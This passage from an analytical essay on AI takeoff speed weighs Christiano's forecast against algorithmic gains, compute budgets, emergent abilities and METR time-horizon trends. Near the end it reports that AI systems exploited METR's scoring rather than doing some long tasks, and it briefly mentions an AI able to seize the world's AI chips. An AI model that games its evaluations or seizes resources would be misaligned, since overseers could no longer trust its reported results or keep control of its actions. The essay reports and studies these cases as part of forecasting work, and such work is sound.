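Nuclear weapons had less of a visible history. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT to twice its power for the same weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace points out that people understood the possibility only when it was already worth a huge effort, and the United States then spent the equivalent of $23 billion on it. Nuclear weapons are the closest historical parallel to Christiano's condition, since large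 resources were available before anyone knew of the method that would use them. The weapons also depended on a newly discovered source of energy, and AI Impacts found only weak evidence about whether they made explosive power cheaper.

### Ideas worth more than four times the compute

By 2026, five years had passed since Christiano's forecast, which is long enough to check it against some candidates.

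In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimated that better core learning algorithms had brought a total gain of probably less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes the Transformer itself and the correction to Kaplan's advice. He attributed perhaps a factor of three to mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 to five smaller changes together, and about two to other techniques. A total below tenfold leaves little room for several ideas worth more than a factor of four each. But published estimates for mixture-of-experts at large scale are well above three, so Byrnes's total may be too low.

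Byrnes checked his estimates against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 GPT-2 had cost seven years earlier. Byrnes suggested that this saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better algorithms and 2.5 from engineering such as faster code. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

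Experiments have also measured the gains from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests because losses on different texts aren't comparable. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain over the oldest.

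Each figure covers more than one idea. The data gain averages about 1.5-fold a year and the recipe gain about 1.24-fold. Changing both together gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, much less than the 44-fold from multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han also warn that the experiments were small. Larger models may benefit less from careful data selection, and many recipe changes mattered because they let developers train larger models at all, a benefit that small runs don't measure.

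Reasoning models are the strongest candidate for a single large gain. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, three years after the forecast. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute would have given the same improvement. It uses a curve relating the pretraining compute of earlier OpenAI models to their test scores to estimate the compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1's score. Dividing this by the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on, gives a gain of about ninefold on a test of graduate-level science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimated gains range from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

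About half of this, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the new training, and the rest from letting the model think for longer before it answers. Each contributes a factor of about three, and a factor of three from training alone would not contradict Christiano's forecast. Longer thinking also uses more compute per answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, wrote 10 to 20 times more tokens with extended thinking. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

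Epoch AI's estimate may also be too low. Later OpenAI models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and may understate the true gain. The gain depends heavily on the task. It was large in mathematics, but about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

At its central value of tenfold, the gain is more than twice the size that Christiano said would surprise him. It is less clear whether it was an innovation in his sense, because large companies had to do a lot of work to develop it. The jump was moderate, equal to about 1.6 years of compute growth at 4.1-fold per year.

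The field also does not seem to have overlooked reinforcement learning on language models for long. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it began to work partly because better data had made the models able to solve some problems before the training started. If that is right, the method became useful only shortly before companies adopted it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to cut the compute it needs, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. A tenfold reduction would contradict Christiano's forecast if it came from one idea. Amodei also estimated that the combined gain was about fourfold a year. Byrnes found that hard to believe, since seven years at that rate would be a 16,000-fold improvement. He suspected that Amodei was counting engineering that only keeps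 larger clusters of chips running efficiently, which other estimates already include under growth in compute. Amodei has seen unpublished results that Byrnes has not, but nobody outside the companies can check the tenfold reductions without a list of them.

Christiano's forecast has therefore done fairly well on published pretraining algorithms and less well on reasoning models. Gains of more than fourfold still occur, but none of the public candidates comes close to the Transformer's advantage over a plain LSTM at large scale.

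Byrnes nevertheless expects a sudden takeoff. He thinks researchers who adopt a new approach quickly get close to the best efficiency it allows, which would explain why the Transformer has improved so little since 2018. He also expects language models to be replaced by an approach that needs little compute and doesn't depend on training data for its abilities. Researchers could then test ideas quickly and reach the approach's limits soon after discovering it. On this view, a long period of small improvements to Transformers is no evidence of how large the next change of approach will be. Byrnes considers the history of language models only weak evidence for this view.

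### Large and small budgets

Forethought argues that growing budgets make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. According to the scaling curves of Gundlach and colleagues, a well-built Transformer needs 3.7 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^15 FLOP. A Transformer built so badly that it wastes nine-tenths of its compute would need 2.7 times more than the LSTM, and a researcher would probably abandon it. To match an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP, a well-built Transformer needs about 340 times less compute, so even the badly built one would need about 34 times less. A researcher working at that scale could find the improvement with much less skill or luck.

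The same curves make improvements hard to notice on a small budget. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could prevent researchers from discovering better algorithms as well as from using them. Tests at several sizes can reveal a steep trend, but only if researchers continue after the first bad results.

Few organisations can afford experiments close to the frontier, which weakens the argument that a field this large would not miss a big improvement. Thousands of researchers may be looking for better methods, but only a few teams could detect a method whose benefit appears at 10^25 FLOP. If those teams keep their results secret, they can't build on one another's work. But they have strong reasons to look, because a tenfold saving on their largest runs would be worth a lot of money.

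The correction to Kaplan's advice is one example. Byrnes points out that finding the error required many expensive runs, but that developers found it fairly soon after it began to matter. An improvement whose gain grows is also likely to be found fairly soon after it begins to matter, because it is hardest to detect while the gain is small.

Delay still makes a discovery more powerful, because the gain keeps growing with compute. Forethought discusses AI 2040, a proposal to raise the largest training runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. Such a policy would deliberately try to increase compute greatly without the methods that make the best use of it, which Christiano's condition requires to happen by accident. Forethought doubts that anyone could keep the better methods undiscovered for that long. If the policy did succeed for several years, whoever then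 found one of those methods would already have the computers to exploit it.

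## How large a gain, at what compute budget, would cause a hard takeoff?

A tenfold gain is worth less than two years of growth in compute, so it would probably not cause a hard takeoff by itself. In Christiano's condition, budgets have grown 100,000-fold since the old methods stopped improving, so most of the jump comes from compute that people already have but can't use well. Today's largest training runs are about a thousand times smaller than 10^30 FLOP, and the methods behind them are still improving. But Byrnes predicts a kind of AI that needs very little compute. If he is right, a huge reserve of unused compute already exists.

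### Two ways to measure a tenfold speed-up

A "speed-up of more than ten times" could mean that a new method reaches an old result with less than a tenth of the compute, or that an old method needs more than ten times the compute to match a new result. The two measures, which Christiano and Yudkowsky distinguished in 2021, give very different numbers at large budgets.

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and Transformers provide an example. At 10^25 FLOP, the reducible losses are:

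LSTM: 39.7 × (10^25)^(−0.067) = 0.84

Transformer: 86.2 × (10^25)^(−0.093) = 0.41

According to the fits, a Transformer needs 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP to reach 0.84, about 2,300 times less than an LSTM. An LSTM needs 4.7 × 10^29 FLOP to reach 0.41, about 47,000 times more than a Transformer.

Both numbers are extrapolated far beyond any measurements. The largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10^17 FLOP, so the first comparison extends its curve by eight orders of magnitude and the second by more than twelve. If the true difference between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger than estimated, and the LSTM's line still passes through the same point at 10^16 FLOP, within the measured range, the saving at 10^25 FLOP could be anywhere from a factor of about 550 to 10,000. The LSTM that matches the Transformer could need anywhere from 3 × 10^28 to 1.4 × 10^31 FLOP, if it kept improving that far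 at all.

If the old method stops improving completely, the second measure is infinite for any new method that gets better results. The first measure depends on which old run we compare with. If the old method stalls at 10^25 FLOP, a 10^30 FLOP run gets the same result. A new method that needs 10^29 FLOP for that result uses a tenth of the compute of the larger run, but 10,000 times as much as the smaller one. A new method that needs only 10^24 FLOP uses a tenth of the compute of even the smaller run.

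Both methods fit Christiano's wording. But with a budget of 10^30 FLOP, the first has ten times the compute it needs to match the old result, and the second has a million times. Measuring the gain at the stall separates the new method's efficiency from the growth in compute budgets.

### Gains in years

The number of years of progress a gain represents is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, a tenfold gain represents log 10 / log 4.1, or 1.6 years. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020.

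Better methods also contribute to the trend. Effective compute is the amount of compute that would give the same performance without them. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year from added compute and better methods combined.

| Gain | Years at 4.1-fold growth | Years at 5-fold growth | Years at 15-fold growth |
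|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2,300 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 47,000 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 5.1 |

The first two columns of years compare a gain with growth in compute alone. AI Impacts compares a jump with all earlier progress, so the last column is closest to its measure of discontinuity. By that measure, even a millionfold gain falls well short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts considers rare. The 15-fold rate is uncertain because it includes an estimate of algorithmic progress.

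### How much compute is waiting

According to the fitted curves, the Transformer's compute saving over the LSTM exceeds tenfold once the LSTM's budget reaches about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, it would use up this budget in about 17 seconds. A gain of more than tenfold was therefore available at budgets far below those of 2017, and no takeoff followed, so the size of the gain alone can't determine whether a takeoff happens.

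The size of a jump also depends on how far budgets have grown since the old method stalled. Call the compute at the stall S, the largest available budget B, and the gain at the stall g. The new method matches the old method's best result with S/g. If a developer then spends the whole of B on one run, that run has J times as much compute as it needs to match the old result:

J = g × B/S

With Christiano's numbers, J is 10 × 10^30/10^25, or a million. Growth in budgets contributes five of the six orders of magnitude, and the better method contributes one. If the new method were only as good as the old one at the stall but kept improving, J would be 100,000, or 8.2 years of growth in compute. With the same tenfold gain but no growth in budgets since the stall, J would be 10.

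The jump would put the field only 1.6 years ahead of the trend before the stall, because most of it would make up for eight years of missed progress. People living through it would still experience all 9.6 years of progress at once.

The formula assumes the developer can put the whole budget into one training run. If 10^30 FLOP is a year's budget for all research, the largest run might use only 2% of it. J would then be 20,000, or about seven years, until the developer moved compute from other work.

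It also assumes a constant gain after the stall, but a gain can keep growing. Forethought gives the example of an idea that is worth a factor of 3 if researchers find it today and 100 if they find it later. If the gain grew as quickly as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, compute budgets would have to increase by more than five orders of magnitude for it to grow from 3 to 100, which would take about nine years.

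### What the jump would buy

A million times more effective compute doesn't always lead to superhuman AI. A notable model in 2017 used about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. A millionfold increase would have produced the equivalent of a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That would have astonished people, but even GPT-4 was not far superhuman. Christiano's condition therefore also depends on where the jump starts. He was describing research on human-level AI, where the same jump could go much further.

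Greenblatt guesses that once AI matches top human experts, each tenfold increase in effective compute allows three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able. A standard deviation here measures the spread of ability among people in a profession. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median.

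Suppose an AI starts at the level of that best person. A tenfold jump would bring it to about 6.2 standard deviations above the median, a level so rare that we would have to search the same profession on more than 500 Earths to find one such person. A 2,300-fold jump adds four standard deviations, about the difference between the median and the 63rd best of the two million. A millionfold jump adds 7.2 standard deviations, more than the distance from the median to the best. Greenblatt also expects the millionfold jump to give about 1,000 times as many copies, each running four times as fast.

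On these numbers, a tenfold jump would be important but would leave AI close to the level of the best humans, while a millionfold jump would be a hard takeoff if it came within months. There is no sharp threshold between them. These estimates depend on the figure of 1.2, which Greenblatt says has huge error bars.

GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on human exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o3 did about one standard deviation better than o1 in programming contests, with ten times the compute. Comparisons outside language models suggest higher returns. Greenblatt estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute from AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself, and 2 to 6 from the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans.

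If the true figure is near 5, a single tenfold gain could take AI from the level of an average professional to that of the best in the world. The language-model evidence is closest to the systems in question, but exams and contests measure only part of what a researcher does. The brain-size estimate is weaker, since bigger brains may go with other advantages.

### Compute budgets in 2026

Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate of just under 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Astra estimate is about ten times Forethought's round figure for the largest runs, and about a thousandth of 10^30 FLOP.

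A company's yearly compute is much larger than its largest training run. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 at just under $10 billion, or about $40 billion a year. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) put the price of 3 × 10^23 FLOP at roughly $200,000. At that price, $40 billion buys 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports that chips now give about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the amount is probably closer to 10^29. It also reports that serving users takes about two-thirds of all AI compute. If Anthropic divides its compute the same way, it has about 3 × 10^28 FLOP a year for research and training.

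*Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, reports that AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s were sold worldwide through 2025. Epoch AI estimates that compute capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach the equivalent of about 50 million H100s by the end of 2026. If all those chips ran for a year at a third of their rated speed, they would do about 10^30 FLOP.

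| Compute | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Christiano's stall point | 10^25 |
| GPT-4, training run | 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4, training run | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra, training run | just under 10^27 |
| Anthropic, research and training for a year | about 3 × 10^28 |
| Anthropic, all uses for a year | about 10^29 |
| All AI chips in the world for a year | about 10^30 |
| Christiano's research budget | 10^30 |

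If Christiano meant the yearly compute of the whole world, we have already reached that level. If he meant one company's research, the leading companies are within two orders of magnitude of it. A single training run of 10^30 FLOP is much further off. To finish it in six months at a third of rated speed, a developer would need the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s, about twice the world's current stock. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world is on pace for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, and the run would take around half of them. At today's prices it would cost roughly $400 billion, ten times what Anthropic spends on compute in a year.

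A training run of 10^30 FLOP would be too large for any single data centre. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, it would perform about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP in six months, so completing a 10^30 FLOP run in that time would take nearly 40 such sites working together.

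If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach 10^30 FLOP in early 2031, but growth may slow before then. Heffernan cites a breakdown of growth since 2018 in which developers each year used 1.7 times as many chips, ran them 1.5 times as long, and got chips that were 1.4 times as fast. Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer can instead start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 when runs stop getting longer. The other two factors alone would give 2.4-fold growth a year, and the largest runs would reach 10^30 FLOP around the end of 2034.

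Chip factories are another limit. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that AI chips already took up about 15% of manufacturing capacity. That share can grow less than sevenfold before further growth has to come from new factories or better chips.

Christiano's exact numbers already look out of date, because methods have not stopped improving at 10^25 FLOP. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. If progress stalled now, at 10^27 FLOP, a reserve of the same relative size would require budgets of 10^32 FLOP, which are seven or eight years away even at recent growth rates.

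### A sudden scale-up

In Christiano's third case, a modest idea makes it worthwhile to use far more compute, and developers quickly do so. He thought there would be little room left to increase compute this way by the time it mattered. Whether he was right differs between the industry as a whole and a single training run.

If two-thirds of the industry's AI compute serves users, moving all of it to research and training would only triple the compute available for that work, slightly more than a year's growth at the recent rate of 2.6-fold per year. Raising spending would take longer. Anthropic's annual compute spending has grown about 90-fold from $433 million in 2023, and another 90-fold increase would bring it to $3.6 trillion. This fits Christiano's argument that each hundredfold increase is harder to pay for than the last.

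The compute used in a single training run could grow by more, because companies divide their compute among users, experiments and several models. A company with 10^29 FLOP a year could train one model on all its chips for six months, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 50 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. That equals about 2.8 years of growth in compute and, by Greenblatt's estimate, would add about two standard deviations of ability.

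The company would have to stop serving customers and cancel its other research, and it would need enough data and fast enough connections between its data centres. It would do this only if it was very confident in the new idea. Smaller test runs could provide that confidence, but they would also give the company reason to scale up in steps.

Someone who controlled all the world's AI chips for six months could scale further, to about 500 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. Gaining that control would take a government, an unusually broad agreement between companies, or an AI able to seize the chips. A sudden scale-up could therefore put one model a few years ahead, but it would probably cause a hard takeoff only if the returns to compute near human level are much higher than Greenblatt's central estimate.

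### A method that needs very little compute

All these calculations assume that human-level AI will need a large share of the frontier's compute. Byrnes disagrees in *Foom & Doom 1*, arguing that language models will never become superintelligent and that their replacement will learn more like the human brain. He expects it to need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. Taking GPT-4 as the reference, that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which ten H100s could do in about twelve days at their rated speed.

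Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. He thinks it uses one fairly simple learning algorithm in nearly every region, and that this algorithm let people invent farming, science and computers without any further change to the brain's design. Since nobody knows how the algorithm works, he concludes that an important idea about learning remains undiscovered. He bases the low compute figure on his views about which computations the brain performs, and he defends it elsewhere.

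He also thinks that once the new AI does anything impressive that language models can't do, making it superintelligent would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. A single training run might cross both thresholds. The AI would not need to improve itself, and it might not reach the market before it was superintelligent, in which case there would be no economic warning.

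This scenario fits the formula for J surprisingly well. The largest training runs already use about 50,000 times more compute than Byrnes thinks human-level AI needs. That is close to the 100,000-fold reserve in Christiano's condition, and budgets would not have to reach 10^30 FLOP first. Limits on chips and money would hardly matter, because tens of thousands of groups could afford the training.

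Greenblatt replied in a comment on the essay that the first working version of a new method is usually inefficient, so someone with a large cluster would get it to work long before anyone could on a gaming computer. Greenblatt expects a much larger system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before a single graphics processor is enough to train a superintelligence.

Crossing the human range would also take more compute. From AlphaGo Zero's results, Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled human player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) takes 30 to 300 times as much. For AI that matches top humans, Greenblatt thinks a gain of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute is more likely. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 40,000 times as much compute.

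That last number is smaller than the 50,000-fold reserve in Byrnes's scenario, so a company with a frontier cluster could still, in principle, cross the whole range at once. Greenblatt's stronger point is that inefficient early versions would use up the reserve. A human brain does very roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime, according to the comment that gave the price of compute. If the first version that matches top experts is 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, as in Greenblatt's example, it needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest runs today are only about three times that size.

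Further progress would then depend mostly on making the method more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. At that pace, a thousandfold reduction would take five to seven years. Byrnes expects a brain-like method to improve much faster, because researchers who understood the basic algorithm could use 100,000 existing neuroscience papers to fill in the details. AI that helps with the research could also shorten the time.

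Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether the new method could be useful before it is complete. Greenblatt thinks developers would combine it with language models and train it to imitate human work, which would bring useful results earlier and make progress smoother. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help, because a person who automatically repeated what others said would probably learn less than one who noticed when something made no sense.

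Another commenter argued that evolution must have found the brain's algorithm in small steps, each useful on its own, so a partial copy should already do something. A third replied that someone copying a finished steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Both arguments are reasonable, because evolution and engineers could assemble the same parts in different orders.

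The brain shows that learning with modest compute is possible, but this is little evidence of how efficient the first artificial version would be, which largely determines the size of the reserve. Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, assuming that no larger group gets to powerful AI first and nobody is deliberately holding back. Greenblatt also gave about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps 400 times the effective compute, before AI can fully automate AI research. Even that jump would be far smaller than the factor of a million in Christiano's condition.

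## Can abilities jump while the scaling curve stays smooth?

Most comparisons between methods so far have used loss, or the compute needed to reach the same loss. But a takeoff depends on whether AI can do things like write a working program, break into a network or prove a theorem. These abilities can appear quite suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. So abilities can jump even if no two scaling curves cross and there is no reserve of unused compute.

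### Many correct steps in a row

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p^100. In this invented example, the error rate per step halves with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute, relative to the first model | Error rate per step | Success on the 100-step task | Task length with a 50% success rate |
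|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | practically 0 | 3 steps |
| 10 | 10% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 100 | 5% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 8% | 27 steps |
| 10,000 | 1.25% | 28% | 55 steps |
| 100,000 | 0.63% | 53% | 111 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 0.31% | 73% | 221 steps |

The error rate falls steadily from top to bottom, but the success rate stays near zero for the first three rows and passes one half in the sixth. If a tester gave the third model 50 tasks like this, it would have a 74% chance of failing all of them, and the tester might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

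Someone who knew the error rate per step could have predicted the rise. The natural logarithm of the success rate is roughly −100 times the error rate, so its magnitude falls by about half with each row. The last column doesn't jump either, since each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task that the model can complete half the time.

Real models can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. If the third model repaired nine out of ten of them, its error rate would fall from 5% to 0.5% and its success rate would rise from 0.6% to 61%. In this example, that ability would improve the success rate more than three tenfold increases in compute would, yet it might hardly affect the model's loss on ordinary text.

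### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. The paper lists dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply.

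*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from researchers' choice of metric. More than 92% of the apparent cases in a large collection of tests appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit. GPT-3 models' arithmetic improved smoothly with size when scored by the number of wrong digits in each answer. Larger tests also showed that small models did better than chance on problems they had seemed unable to solve.

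This is a good reason to expect that developers could predict many jumps, but it doesn't make the jumps harmless. One false step invalidates a proof, and an attack on a computer network can fail even if most of its steps succeed, so the all-or-nothing metric is the one that matters for tasks like these. To predict success, developers also need to know which steps a task requires and how to measure each one, which is much easier for arithmetic than for scientific research.

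Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on several tests, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value. This held even with metrics that give partial credit.

Luck in training can also produce an apparent jump. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the same small Transformers many times on tasks such as addition. They changed only the random seed, which sets details like the network's starting values. On some tasks the results fell into two groups. Some runs learned a method that worked on longer problems than those in training, while others mostly failed.

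Suppose a successful training run scores 95% and a failed one scores 5%. If the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% across five model sizes, the average score rises steadily from 14% to 86%. But someone who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 5% and 95%. This can mislead them, because the size at which the first high score appears depends partly on luck.

In these experiments, successful and failed runs differ in real ability, so a finer-grained metric wouldn't remove the gap. The probability of success changes smoothly with scale. Frontier training runs are so expensive that developers rarely repeat one at the same size, so they usually can't tell how much of an apparent jump was luck. However, most of Zhao and colleagues' evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks, and nobody knows how common such splits between runs are at the frontier.

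### When the loss barely moved

OpenAI recently published the pretraining losses of its models, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a standard measure for comparing developers. The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. The loss then fell a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a newer internal model has a lower loss still.

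Part of the flat stretch might be measurement error. OpenAI admits that it measured the loss on a small amount of text, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Zvi doubts that such problems explain the shape of the curve.

If the data are roughly right, takeoff speed can't reliably be judged from loss alone. Compute-equivalent gains calculated at equal loss would miss most of the abilities OpenAI's models acquired in those three years. Yudkowsky responded to the graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A scaling curve can predict the next model's loss fairly well without showing much about what that model will be able to do.

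### A change of slope in combined measures

To follow ability over time, researchers combine many tests into one index. The method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%. Harder questions can extend the same scale, so the Epoch Capabilities Index can keep rising after models have nearly perfect scores on older tests. The index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

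Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year on this index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The slope changed without a jump in level, so the models' lead over the old trend starts at zero and grows by about 7 points a year, or about 0.875 years of progress at the old rate. If the faster pace held, the lead had reached about 2.3 years by December 2026. At that rate, it would take more than 11 years from April 2024 to reach the ten-year lead that AI Impacts considers rare.

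Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for both jumps and faster trends. It fits eight types of curve to older results and checks how well each predicts the following six months. On three of four measures, the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models. That line started at a higher level than the line for other models and was two to three times as steep, so reasoning models seem to have brought both a jump and a faster trend.

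On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems, progress didn't speed up. Models had only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of setup. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes any break hard to detect. On the other three measures, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two straight lines. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by the index's developers, acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single break.

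A more recent case shows how a few extra models can change whether progress looks like a jump. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show only a single step up at Claude Mythos. Adding the unreleased models produces a steeper line instead of a step.

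If the acceleration was a step, progress will continue at the old rate, but if the line has become steeper, the lead will keep growing. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a breakthrough, new data or a hiring spree might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks most of the acceleration comes from AI's help with research.

METR pointed out two other weaknesses in its estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Slow progress is plausible because OpenAI's pretraining loss improved little in those years, although Anthropic's may have changed differently.

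Another problem with such an index is that its formula sets the spacing between levels, so a point is not a fixed amount of anything. A formula that stretched the top of the scale could turn a straight line into an accelerating one. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work, and none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

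### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in a more familiar unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people first do the tasks, which are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since an AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person.

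The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a fitted doubling time of 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that pace, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. In the 100-step example, the error rate per step would have to halve every 129 days to produce the same growth.

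METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could still be distorted if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

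Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long 228 tasks took humans with how difficult they were for AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI hardly increased. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed the easier range by about the end of 2024, so this effect can't explain why the trend got faster around then. If anything, the later doublings represent more progress than the earlier ones.

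METR's tests are also running out of tasks that the newest models can't do. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged that in at least 16% of the runs scored as successes, the AI had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

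Critics think the approach exaggerates what AI can do. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the artificial tasks and to METR's small and biased sample of people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tasks inside AI companies are much messier. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

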